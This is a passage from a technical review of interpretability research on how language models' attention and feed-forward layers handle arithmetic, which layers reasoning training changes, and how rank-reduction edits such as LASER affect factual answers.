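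Li and colleagues found that their edits worked best in the attention layers they had located. But their edit makes the layer respond to the failed question as it does to the easy one, which is almost the same operation as the swap they used to locate it, so the agreement isn't surprising. Pruning and quantization are much less like patching, because they change a layer's output on every token of every prompt and add errors instead of restoring a correct value.

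## Interventions on arithmetic and mathematics problems

To add two numbers, a model has to bring them together and then compute a sum that isn't in the prompt. In Dong and colleagues' small models with fixed attention weights, the feed-forward layers had to do most of the adding. Interventions on pretrained models suggest that they divide the work in the same way, although they could have learned to divide it differently.

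### Moving the numbers and adding them

In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) used activation patching on questions such as "What is the sum of 25 and 7?" They replaced the output of one attention or feed-forward layer at a time, at one token position, with its output from a run with different numbers. In GPT-J, the effects were largest in the first feed-forward layer at the numbers, attention layers 11 to 18 at the last token, and feed-forward layers around layer 20 at the last token.

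This order suggests that attention carries the numbers to the last token and that feed-forward layers there turn them into an answer. But copying a layer's output can change the answer even if that layer only passes the numbers along, so the researchers repeated the test with pairs of questions that have the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. A layer that represents the numbers should still affect the prediction, while a layer that represents the result should have almost no effect. The same attention layers still had a marked effect, but the effect of the late feed-forward layers nearly disappeared.

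Stolfo and colleagues summarized this with the late layers' share of the total effect of all feed-forward layers,

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{\text{late}} \log(1 + E)}{\sum_{\text{all}} \log(1 + E)}$$

where $E$ is the effect of patching one feed-forward layer at one position, and "late" means the upper half of the stack at the last token. For GPT-J:

| Task | Share of late feed-forward layers |
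|---|---|
| Arithmetic, different results | 40.2% |
| Arithmetic, same result | 4.4% |
| Finding a number in the prompt | 8.7% |
| Recalling a fact | 4.2% |

The share compares feed-forward layers only with one another, so it doesn't measure their importance relative to attention. It does show that these late layers matter much more for arithmetic than for recalling facts, where the main effect came from early feed-forward layers at the subject of the question. Feed-forward layers can therefore recall facts at one point in the model and calculate at another.

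A small model trained from scratch in *Assign and Add* (2026) developed a similar arrangement. Its second attention layer picks out the numbers to add, and the feed-forward layer after it is critical to the addition.

### How rough rules add up to an answer

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how the feed-forward layers of Llama-3-8B produce arithmetic results. They first kept all the feed-forward layers but only a few attention heads, replacing the output of each remaining head with its average. Addition, subtraction and division needed six heads each, and multiplication needed 20. This reduced model kept 96% of the full model's performance by their measure. Three of the heads serve all four operations, and each copies one part of the problem (the first number, the operator or the second number) to the last token.

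The researchers then tested the hidden units of the feed-forward layers, which they call neurons. For each operation, 200 of the 14,336 neurons in each layer of the model's upper half were enough to produce the right answers when the others were again set to their averages. The researchers could match 91% of these neurons to a simple rule about the numbers in the question or the result. A rule might require a value to lie in a certain range, leave a certain remainder when divided by some number, or contain certain digits.

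Take 236 − 68 = 168. In Llama-3-8B, one neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and another in layer 29 responds to results that are multiples of 8. Each raises the scores of numbers that fit its rule. Add a third rule of the digit type, for results that end in 8:

| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Multiple of 8 | Ends in 8 | Rules satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
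| 158 | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| 160 | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| **168** | yes | yes | yes | **3** |
| 176 | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| 208 | no | yes | yes | 2 |

Only 168 satisfies all three. Suppose that every number from 0 to 999 starts with the same score and that each rule adds 5 to the numbers that satisfy it. There are 29 numbers that satisfy exactly two rules, 195 that satisfy one and 775 that satisfy none, so the softmax gives

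$$P(168) = \frac{e^{15}}{e^{15} + 29e^{10} + 195e^{5} + 775} \approx 0.83$$

Together, the three rules make 168 by far the most likely answer, though none of them identifies it alone. Without the range rule, 168 would tie with 24 other numbers, and its probability would fall below 4%.

The real model has many more rules, and they overlap, so it depends less on any one of them. When Nikankin and colleagues disabled all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the questions it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Disabling neurons from several of the rules that applied to a question reduced accuracy much more than disabling the same number from rules that didn't apply. The model's wrong answers also fit this account. When the model answered incorrectly, the relevant neurons were present, but on average they raised the correct answer's score slightly less than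 when it answered correctly.

Whole layers can be redundant too. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes an arithmetic circuit in which the feed-forward layer with the strongest direct signal for the answer was unnecessary. As with self-repair on other tasks, this doesn't mean engineers could delete every such layer at once.

These neurons work like the key-value memories that Geva and colleagues described, with keys that match patterns in the numbers and values that favour plausible answers. But no neuron has to store the fact that 236 − 68 is 168, and the neurons' rules can be combined to answer questions that were not in the training data. Nikankin and colleagues place this mechanism between memorization and a general algorithm. If so, feed-forward layers calculate using memory, and compressing them as if they only stored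 facts could damage the calculation. Models have lost arithmetic ability when researchers edited feed-forward weights to remove memorized text.

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) argue that the rules are more organized than this account suggests. They found largely separate groups of feed-forward neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits. In one test, while a model added 347 and 231, they replaced the activations of only the units group with those from a run on 261 + 512. The answer changed from 578 to 573, taking its last digit from the other sum, 773. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps changed only the intended digit in 33% to 68.5% of additions, depending on the digit. None of these sums required carrying, which makes a digit of the answer depend on the digits to its right.

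The two accounts are compatible, since a rule about the last digit can belong to a group for the units, but they differ widely on how many neurons arithmetic uses. About 60% of the neurons in a typical layer of Llama 3 8B belonged to one of the digit groups for addition, compared with the 1.4% that Nikankin and colleagues found to be enough. The larger figure includes neurons that respond to digits even if the model doesn't need them. The smaller figure may understate how many neurons a pruned model would need, because the researchers set the other neurons to their average values on arithmetic questions, whereas pruning would remove them.

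### Evidence from other models and other kinds of question

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) report in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* that the division of labour between attention and feed-forward layers appears in models that are good at arithmetic and is missing in those that aren't. They compared GPT-NeoX-20B, which got 79% to 100% of simple sums and subtractions right, with GPT-2 XL, which got at most 8%. They used the logit lens to read the most likely next token after each attention and feed-forward layer. In GPT-NeoX, the first number in a large addition became the top prediction after at least one attention layer in 49% of questions, and the second number did in 45%. Neither number became the top prediction after a feed-forward layer. In GPT-2 XL, the predictions were similar after both kinds of layer.

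The two models are old and also differ in size and training, so comparing them can't show that the division of labor between layers makes a model good at arithmetic. Even GPT-NeoX answered no more than 12% of questions with three numbers correctly.

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, tested the division more directly by restricting when attention could move information. They used sums of three numbers, which Llama-3-8B answers correctly 99.4% of the time, and changed the model in three steps:

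1. In the first 15 layers, they replaced each position's vector with its average over many sums that had the same token there. The vector could still represent "a number, in a sum", but nothing about the other numbers.
2. In the next two layers, they let the last token read all the others. The other tokens could read only themselves and the token that marks the beginning of the text.
3. In the remaining 15 layers, they applied the same restriction to the last token.

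The restricted model still correctly answered 99.5% of the questions the full model got right. Two layers of communication were therefore enough, and the rest of the calculation took place at the last token alone. The model did not need to add the first two numbers at an earlier position, unlike on two-hop questions, where the bridge entity often appears before the last token.

Attention could still contribute to the calculation in those last 15 layers. In Huben and Morris' construction, a head imitates a hidden unit using only the current position and one constant token, and the restricted model has both. But a layer's 32 heads could replace only 32 of its 14,336 hidden units this way, so the feed-forward layers probably do most of the calculation.

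The restriction worked less well on multiplication, where the model kept only 71% of the correct answers. It failed on word problems and code, where a model has to work out which numbers to use and what to do with them.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that the later part of a calculation is much the same whether it is written as symbols, as a word problem or as Python code. In three Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, many of the most important late feed-forward neurons were the same in all three formats. The researchers then took calculations that the 8-billion-parameter model got right as code or as a word problem but wrong as symbols. Copying the activity of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, and 80% to 85%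 of the failed multiplications. Copying the activity of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

The researchers conclude that the failures come from how active the shared neurons are, not from the model using different neurons for each format. That is plausible, but the experiment is better evidence about where the answer appears than about why the model failed. The successful run already contains the right answer. If these neurons write the answer into the residual stream, copying their activations from that run would repair the output even when the original mistake was in an earlier layer, such as an attention layer that retrieved the wrong number.

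Nikankin and colleagues found the same arrangement in Llama 3 70B, the largest open model in these studies. A few attention heads feed late feed-forward layers. The digit groups were harder to isolate, and swapping one group changed only the intended digit in 15% to 33.5% of additions.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, also provides some evidence. In its attribution graph for 36 + 59, one pathway estimates a total near 92 and another computes the last digit, 5, and together they produce 95. This resembles the rough rules in Llama. But the graph treats attention as fixed, so it can't confirm the division between attention and feed-forward layers. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the circuit studies mostly use short questions that the models answer immediately.

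### Critical layers for mathematics

Word problems and competition problems need many calculations and a plan for combining them. To test which parts of a model this depends on, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) zeroed all the weights in one block at a time in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*. They used four versions each of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B: the base model, an instruction-tuned model, one distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and one trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

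On GSM8K and MATH-500, removing certain blocks (15 and 18 in Llama, 23 in Qwen) lowered accuracy by 60% to 80%. On TriviaQA, no middle block stood out, and the largest drops were between 10% and 30%. (Removing the earliest blocks stopped the models from writing coherent text.) The same blocks were critical for maths in all four versions of each model and at every level of difficulty. Nepal and colleagues conclude that pre-training establishes which layers matter and that later training leaves this pattern largely unchanged.

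Part of the large contrast between maths and trivia may come from the number of steps. Suppose removing one block spoils 5% of a model's calculations and removing another spoils 20%. Accuracy would be 95% and 80% on a problem with one calculation, but 81% and 41% on a problem with four. A moderately important block can therefore look critical on long solutions. Trivia questions are less subject to this effect because they usually need only one fact.

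The published examples also suggest that some of the damage is to arithmetic rather than planning. One problem says that a girl reads 8 pages in 20 minutes and asks how long she would take to read 120 pages. Without block 23, the Qwen base model correctly set up the division of 120 by 0.4, but got 2,400 instead of 300. Without block 15, the Llama base model calculated 20/8 as 4.

*Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (2025) tests separately whether a model can turn a word problem into an expression such as 36 + 47 and whether it can calculate 83 from that expression. Without a chain of thought, models were better at forming the expression than their final answers suggested, and writing out the steps mainly helped with the calculation. A drop on GSM8K after compression could therefore mean that a model can still form the right expression but makes more mistakes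 in calculating it.

Removing a whole block can show that the block matters, but not whether its attention layer or its feed-forward layer is responsible, so Nepal and colleagues also removed each layer separately in the instruction-tuned models. In Qwen's block 23 and Llama's block 15, both layers contributed to the drop. In Llama's block 18, removing the feed-forward layer did about as much damage as removing the whole block, while removing the attention layer had little effect.

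The result for Llama fits the arithmetic studies well. Mamidanna and colleagues found that attention brings the numbers together in layers 15 and 16, and their restricted model also worked for Llama-3.1-8B. If the critical feed-forward layer helps to calculate the answer, one would expect it to come shortly afterwards. An engineer who followed the common view by removing the feed-forward layer in block 18 and protecting the attention layer would have made the wrong choice for mathematics.

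The same blocks can be critical before and after training without doing the same thing, because removing a block measures only how much the model depends on it. Training can also change which layers matter when a model learns a task it was poor at. After Stolfo and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on a small set of questions with three numbers, its accuracy reached about 40%, and the late feed-forward layers' share of the effect rose from 13.5% to 24.7%.

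## What changes when a base model is trained to reason

Developers make a reasoning model by further training an ordinary language model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict long worked solutions, usually written by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own solutions, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Neither method changes the architecture, so researchers can subtract the old weights from the new ones, move parts from one model to the other, or repeat the training with some parts frozen.

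Shao and Wu did all three and concluded that one attention matrix, the output projection, matters most for reasoning. Most later experiments suggest that the feed-forward layers matter more.

### The case for the output projection

Shao and Wu first compared DeepSeek's R1-distilled models, which have 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, with the Qwen and Llama models DeepSeek started from. For each type of matrix, they measured the change as the square root of the sum of the squared weight differences. The output projection changed at least twice as much as any other matrix in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, and the second most in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. This is surprising because larger matrices should tend to have larger totals, and the output projection is much smaller than any feed-forward matrix. The result may have little to do with reasoning, though, because a matrix can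 change a lot without much effect on the model's answers.

They then replaced one type of matrix throughout Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with the version from the reasoning model, without any further training, and tested the hybrids on AIME 2024:

| Part taken from the reasoning model | Accuracy | Problems solved, out of 30 | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.067 | 2 | 2,421 |
| Output projections | 0.200 | 6 | 5,418 |
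| Query, key and value matrices | 0.000 | 0 | 2,058 |
| Feed-forward layers | 0.000 | 0 | 15,532 |
| Everything | 0.233 | 7 | 11,892 |

With only the output projections swapped, the model came within one problem of the full reasoning model. But it solved six problems, only four more than the original model. If the two models' eight correct answers had been distributed at random among their 60 attempts, the hybrid would have had at least six of them about 13% of the time.

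The feed-forward hybrid wrote repetitive nonsense ("walking speeds increase speeds faster"). Because the model is so badly broken, the result shows only that the new feed-forward layers don't work with the old attention layers, not where reasoning happens. The feed-forward swap also replaces far more weights than the output-projection swap, about 27 billion parameters compared with 1.7 billion in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

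At 7 billion parameters, swapping in new output projections still made the answers longer but no longer brought notable improvements on hard problems, and swapping the normalization weights as well didn't help. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) swapped the output projection of one layer at a time between Llama-3.1-8B and its R1-distilled counterpart. On GSM8K, the original model gained slightly from the distilled model's projections in its middle layers, while the distilled model lost up to 6 percentage points when it received one of the original model's projections. The output projections therefore carry some of what training added, but this experiment didn't swap feed-forward matrices for comparison.

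### Training only some of the matrices

Because the swaps failed in larger models, Shao and Wu fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions, each time with different parts frozen. These are the accuracies for the 32-billion-parameter model, in percent:

| Trained parts | Trained parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 16.7 | 83.6 | 48.5 |
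| Embedding matrices | 1.5B | 20.0 | 75.6 | 44.4 |
| Embedding matrices and output projections | 3.2B | 36.7 | 89.0 | 52.0 |
| Embedding matrices and all attention matrices | 5.6B | 30.0 | 88.6 | 52.5 |
| Everything | 32.8B | 36.7 | 90.6 | 59.1 |

Every training run also included the normalization weights. The share of the full gain that a partly trained model recovers is

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{\text{partly trained} - \text{original}}{\text{fully trained} - \text{original}}$$

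Training the output projections recovers 100% of the reasoning model's gain over the base model on AIME, where both trained models solved 11 problems and the base model solved 5. On MATH-500 the share is (89.0 − 83.6)/(90.6 − 83.6), or 77%, and on GPQA it is only 33%. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the figures are 100%, 61% and 44%. The claim that output projections dominate reasoning therefore depends heavily on the benchmark, and the support for it is strongest on AIME, which has the fewest problems.

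The embeddings and normalization weights alone can't explain the gains, since training only those lowered two of the three scores. But they made up nearly half of the trained parameters in the run that included the output projections, and Shao and Wu report that training failed to converge with the embeddings frozen. The experiment therefore can't isolate the effect of the output projections.

A more serious gap is that no run trained the feed-forward layers without the attention layers. Training the output projections, with some help from the embeddings, was enough for much of the gain, but training the feed-forward layers might have been enough too, or worked better. Shao and Wu suspect that the fully trained model used its feed-forward layers to memorize the training set, because its training loss fell in a way that suggested overfitting. Yet that model scored at least as well as the others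 on all three benchmarks, so any memorizing did no visible harm.

### Disabling matrices during a conversation

Shao and Wu also suggest that the other matrices are mainly responsible for fluent conversation. To test this, they disabled one type of matrix at a time in blocks 5 to 30 of the 64-block Qwen2.5-32B, by setting its weights to zero or replacing them with random numbers. The model still gave sensible replies after they disabled the output projections, but disabling the query, key or feed-forward matrices made it produce nonsense. The published ratings come from a single conversation, although the researchers say others looked similar.

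The attention formula explains part of this pattern without assuming that the model separates reasoning from conversation. Setting either the value matrix or the output projection to zero makes the layer's output $a_t$ zero, so the two changes are equivalent, and the model gave sensible replies after both. Setting the queries or keys to zero makes every attention score equal, so each head averages all the earlier positions evenly and adds the result to the residual stream. The model evidently works better with no attention output in these blocks than with an even average.

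The test also shows only that the model can converse with the output projections disabled. The proposed division of labour would require the model to lose its ability to solve problems as well, and the test did not measure reasoning.

### Adapters on attention and feed-forward layers

The missing comparison between attention and feed-forward training appears in Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by John Schulman and others at the AI company. LoRA freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains a small addition to it:

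$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

Here $\gamma$ is a constant, and the rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$. For an $m \times n$ matrix, LoRA trains $r(m+n)$ numbers instead of $mn$. Researchers can put these additions, called adapters, on only some of the matrices.

In Llama-3.1-8B, adapters on the attention matrices had a higher training loss than adapters on the feed-forward matrices, although the two had similar numbers of parameters (0.25 billion at rank 256 for attention and 0.24 billion at rank 128 for feed-forward). Adding attention adapters to feed-forward adapters brought no further improvement. The results were the same in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model.

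Attention adapters also did worse than feed-forward adapters in supervised training on reasoning examples and in reinforcement learning on the MATH problems. In the supervised test, both kinds of adapter had the same rank, which gave the feed-forward ones about twice as many parameters. The difference in size probably matters little for reinforcement learning, where rank-1 adapters on all the matrices matched full training. Thinking Machines Lab tuned the learning rate separately for each setting, while Shao and Wu used the same rate throughout.

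The lab's proposed explanation isn't specific to reasoning. Early in fine-tuning, the effect of one training example on another depends on the dot product of their gradients,

$$K(i,j) = g_i \cdot g_j$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the log-probability of token $i$ with respect to the weights. The dot product is a sum over all the weights, so the layers with the most weights usually contribute most to it. Adapters on the feed-forward layers can therefore imitate full fine-tuning better than adapters on attention, whatever the task. This would explain why feed-forward layers are a good place to train a model, but it doesn't show that they do the reasoning.

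### An adapter of rank 1

In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) added adapters of rank 1, the lowest possible, to every attention and feed-forward matrix of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Shao and Wu also fine-tuned. They trained the adapters on 1,000 chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1. The adapters have fewer than 10 million parameters in total, less than 0.03% of the model's, but recovered 73% of the gain from full fine-tuning on AIME 2024, 86% on MATH-500 and 90% on GPQA Diamond.

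The researchers then deleted either the attention adapters or the feed-forward adapters from the trained model. Accuracies are in percent:

| Model | AIME 2024 (no figures) | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.3 | 83.4 | 49.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 60.0 | 92.2 | 59.1 |
| All rank-1 adapters | 50.0 | 91.0 | 58.1 |
| Attention adapters deleted | 36.7 | 90.0 | 51.5 |
| Feed-forward adapters deleted | 13.3 | 84.4 | 50.5 |

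On the two mathematics benchmarks, deleting the feed-forward adapters hurt performance much more than deleting the attention adapters, and on AIME it left the model worse than the original. On GPQA, deleting either set removed most of the gain.

All of the adapters in this comparison were trained together, so each may depend on the others, a weakness that the adapter experiments at Thinking Machines Lab avoid. If the attention adapters had been trained alone, they might have learned to do more, as the output projections did in Shao and Wu's runs. Still, the rank-1 adapters recovered 90% of the GPQA gain, against 33% for the output projections, with a tiny fraction of the trained parameters. The two studies used different worked solutions and test settings, so this is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that small changes spread across the model can work better than large ones concentrated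 in the output projections.

### Blending and inserting trained weights

The nearest thing to a 2026 replication of the module swaps gave the opposite result. So, Wu and Lin (2026), in *GRIP*, blended two versions of Qwen3-4B, one that writes long chains of thought (Thinking) and one that answers more directly (Instruct). For each part of the model,

$$\theta = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{Thinking}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{Instruct}}$$

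They varied $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 for either the attention layers or the feed-forward layers and kept everything else at an even blend. This avoids much of the mismatch that makes an outright swap fail. They averaged accuracy over five benchmarks in mathematics, science questions and programming.

Moving the attention layers from Instruct to Thinking barely affected accuracy, which stayed between 69.0% and 72.2%, and made the answers 26% longer. Accuracy varied more when the feed-forward layers were moved, from 61.2% to 78.2%, and the answers became 178% longer. The best combination, with the feed-forward layers at $\alpha = 0.9$ and the attention layers still at an even blend, did better than any blend that used the same $\alpha$ for the whole model.

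This is the best direct evidence against the output projection's dominance, although it comes from one pair of 4-billion-parameter models. The attention layers were always at least half Thinking while the feed-forward layers varied, so attention may still have supplied something essential. In another experiment, So and colleagues trained a separate $\alpha$ for each layer, rewarding answers that were both correct and short. In the middle of the stack, the feed-forward layers ended up closer to Instruct than the attention layers, with an average $\alpha$ of about 0.55 compared with 0.7. The resulting model was slightly more accurate on average than the Thinking model and used 27% fewer tokens. The Thinking model's feed-forward layers therefore seem to add some length that the answers don't need.

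In *Learning to Foresee*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and a stronger model guides it at every token. They applied the changes from training to the original Qwen3-8B-Base, one group of neighbouring layers at a time. For each group, they changed only the feed-forward matrices or only the attention matrices, then measured accuracy on MATH-500. Feed-forward changes generally helped more than attention changes, and both helped most in the middle layers.

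The same study weakens the argument from weight differences, because reinforcement learning made large changes near the bottom and top of the stack, where inserting them improved accuracy least. The size of a change is therefore a poor guide to its importance, at least when comparing layers at different depths. Cai and colleagues also restored the original input embeddings in fully trained models and found almost no effect on reasoning. The embeddings that Shao and Wu had to train may therefore have mattered mainly because so much else was frozen.

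### Where reinforcement learning changes the weights

Reinforcement learning appears to leave many weights unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after training. Supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 18.8% of the stored weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% unchanged. Earlier work had taken these unchanged weights as a sign that reinforcement learning trains a small subnetwork and that the other weights receive no gradient.

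Zhu and colleagues found that rounding hides many of the changes. Models usually store weights in a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits, so very small changes disappear. When the researchers raised the learning rate, most of the apparently untouched weights also changed.

The visible changes still follow a pattern. In five runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and algorithms, the researchers took the weights that either of two runs had changed and measured how many both had changed. In block 13, this overlap was between 55% and 60% for every type of matrix, compared with the 37% to 47% expected by chance. The chance figures also give a rough idea of how much of each matrix changed. If every run changes a fraction $p$ of a matrix at random, the expected overlap is

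$$\frac{p^2}{2p - p^2} = \frac{p}{2-p}$$

The chance figure of 37.3% for the output projection gives $p \approx 0.54$, compared with 0.61 to 0.62 for the feed-forward matrices and 0.64 for the value matrix. By this estimate, reinforcement learning changed a smaller share of the weights in the output projection than in any other matrix in the block.

Results differ in other models. *PRISM* (2026) counted the weights that changed by more than 1% during reinforcement learning. The value matrices and output projections had the largest shares of changed weights in both Granite-3.3 (5.7% and 5.6%) and Nemotron-H (8.5% and 7.2%). This partly agrees with Shao and Wu, but a count of changed weights doesn't measure the effect of the changes.

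The location of a weight change may reveal little about what the change does. Zhu and colleagues rotated or reordered attention weights in some layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing what the model computed, then trained it. In those layers, the positions of the changes overlapped with those from an ordinary training run only as much as expected by chance, while in the other layers the overlap remained high. The positions within a matrix therefore depended on how the pretrained weights were arranged, even though the arrangement did not affect what the layer computed.

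### Switching on existing abilities

The results for output projections and feed-forward layers can both hold because the two write to the same residual stream. If $z_t$ is the combined result of the attention heads and $u_t$ is the vector that enters the feed-forward layer's down matrix, a trained block produces

$$h_t^{\text{out}} = h_t + (W_O + \Delta W_O)\,z_t + (W_{\text{down}} + \Delta W_{\text{down}})\,u_t$$

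Attention and feed-forward layers both add their outputs to the residual stream, and later blocks receive only the sum. If a model needs a particular signal to start working through a problem, training could add it by changing either the attention output projection ($\Delta W_O$) or the feed-forward down-projection ($\Delta W_{\text{down}}$). In that case, training only the attention output projections can work well, even if the change is easier to make in the feed-forward layers.

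A simple signal seems to account for part of what reinforcement learning adds. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) examined the changes to the output projections and down matrices in Olmo-3-7B after reinforcement learning with LoRA. The trained and original models differed most in how they began their answers. At that point, the changes acted along very few directions, with an average effective number of 1.62 for the down matrices and 1.56 for the output projections, where 1 would mean a single direction. In later layers, the changes pushed the model towards openings such as "Okay" and line breaks. These measurements show what the changes push towards, but not their exact effect on the answer, because they leave out what later layers do with the signal.

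Reinforcement learning also supplies too little information to create many new abilities. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that each attempted solution provides about one bit, since the reward mainly reflects whether the answer was right. Its experiment on MATH used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, or about 320,000 bits. Rank-1 adapters for Llama-3.1-8B have 3 million parameters, which can easily hold that much information. A model can learn when to use its abilities from so little information, but the abilities themselves must come mostly from pretraining. This fits the finding by Nepal and colleagues that the same blocks are critical for mathematics before and after training.

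Small adapters aren't always enough, however. In *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026), adapters of rank 128 recovered most of the gain from supervised reasoning training in Qwen2.5-7B but fell far short of full fine-tuning in Qwen2.5-3B. The smaller model may have had fewer useful abilities to switch on and may have needed to learn more during fine-tuning. The researchers themselves point to adapter capacity and the details of training.

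Changes in attention patterns are just as hard to interpret as changes in weights. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) found that, after reinforcement learning, models that read images attended more to the image while reasoning, mainly in the middle and later layers. But queries and keys depend on the residual stream, so changing feed-forward weights in earlier layers can also change attention patterns. In Dong and colleagues' small models, training produced useful attention patterns even with the query and key matrices frozen.

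*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which training changes a different layer from the one that does the calculation. The feed-forward layer already performs each step correctly, and its weights stay fixed. Reinforcement learning trains only the attention layer, which learns to pick the right input for each step. Comparing the weights before and after training would therefore show changes only in attention, even though damaging the feed-forward layer would ruin every step. This division is an assumption, not a finding about real models, but pretrained models do arithmetic in a similar way, with attention supplying the numbers and feed-forward layers producing the result.

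The output projections hold about 5% of the parameters in Qwen2.5-32B, so an engineer can leave them uncompressed with little loss of compression overall, in case Shao and Wu are right about their importance. But even if training changed only these projections, the other 95% of the parameters might not be safe to compress, because the model may still use them at every step of its reasoning.

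## Editing feed-forward weights to remove memorized content

Researchers have also tested the common view by deleting parts of feed-forward matrices in trained models. They split a matrix into many simple components, remove most of them, and test the model again without retraining. The results depend heavily on how they choose the components to remove.

### Cutting a matrix to a fraction of its rank

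Any matrix $W$ is a sum of simple components:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$$

This is its singular value decomposition. Each component projects the input onto $v_i$, scales the result by its strength $\sigma_i$, and adds that multiple of $u_i$ to the output. The rank is the number of components with nonzero strength. Keeping only the $r$ strongest components gives the closest matrix of rank $r$, so this is a natural way to simplify a matrix without knowing anything about its inputs.

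Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, applied this to one matrix at a time and called the method LASER, for layer-selective rank reduction. In GPT-J, they could remove most of the rank of an attention matrix with little effect on factual questions. Cutting early feed-forward matrices made the answers worse, but from about layer 20 of 28 it made them better. The best single cut for CounterFact, a set of factual questions, kept only 1% of the rank of one matrix in the last feed-forward layer. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the best cut for each model and task:

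| Benchmark | GPT-J | with LASER | Llama 2 7B | with LASER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact (facts) | 13.1 | 24.0 | 35.6 | 37.6 |
| WikidataQA (facts) | 51.8 | 65.9 | 59.5 | 62.0 |
| FEVER (true and false claims) | 50.2 | 56.2 | 59.3 | 64.5 |
| HotPotQA (multi-hop questions) | 19.6 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 17.2 |
| Epistemic Reasoning (what follows from a statement about beliefs) | 37.1 | 38.3 | 44.8 | 63.4 |

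The first three of these benchmarks test knowledge of the world, although Sharma and colleagues describe them all as reasoning benchmarks. HotPotQA comes closest to testing multi-step reasoning, and performance on it hardly changed. A small transformer trained on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle that requires planning, solved 50.7% of its puzzles before LASER and 53% after.

The large gain on Epistemic Reasoning may not reflect better logic. The task has two possible answers, so GPT-J's 37.1% is worse than flipping a coin. Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues (2025), in *Compress to Impress*, raised the score to 62.9% with a refined version of LASER. The two scores add up to 100%, as they would if the model had switched from always giving one answer to always giving the other. Llama 2's 63.4% is close to 62.9% and may have the same explanation.

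The best layer and rank also differed between tasks. For GPT-J, the best layer was 27 for CounterFact, 24 for FEVER and 14 for guessing a person's gender from a biography. Sreeram and colleagues count 504 combinations per task in a full search for GPT-J (28 layers, two matrices per layer and nine degrees of reduction). Sharma and colleagues used a fifth of each dataset for the search and the rest for the final test, so the gains aren't just overfitting to the test questions. But the gains apply to a model adjusted for one task, and the same cut could do harm on another.

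### What LASER removes

When LASER corrected one of GPT-J's answers, the original answer was usually a common word such as "the" or "of". Sharma and colleagues then ran the model with only the weak components that LASER removes, and it produced either common words or wrong answers of the right kind, such as the wrong language for a question about someone's mother tongue. They suggest that these components conflict with the strong ones, which leads the unedited model to answer with a common word.

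Chen and colleagues, whose small models stored a similar habit in a feed-forward layer, give an example from Pythia-1B. These are its probabilities for the word after "Madrid is located in":

| Next word | Full model | With LASER |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.499 | 0.027 |
| Spain | 0.079 | 0.300 |
| a | 0.069 | 0.002 |
| southern | 0.023 | 0.044 |
| northern | 0.021 | 0.046 |

Some of the gain for "Spain" comes from suppressing "the" and "a". If LASER had lowered only those two words' probabilities and scaled up all the others equally, "Spain" would have reached about 0.18. The remaining increase suggests that the cut also helped the model favour the right answer over other specific words.

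The full model wasn't really wrong, though, since "Madrid is located in the centre of Spain" is a good sentence. The model already had the fact, and LASER made it more likely to state it immediately, as a quiz requires. In support of this reading, Sreeram and colleagues found that 100 examples were usually enough to choose a good cut, and they concluded that the method mostly adapts a model to the style of the prompts. Predictions of ordinary text became slightly worse, with GPT-J's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rising from 4.8 to 5.0 after a cut to a feed-forward input matrix.

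The corrected answers were mostly facts that appear rarely in GPT-J's training data. Late feed-forward layers evidently store some rare facts in their strongest components, or at least the model can produce those facts without the weak components.

### Sorting components by loss curvature

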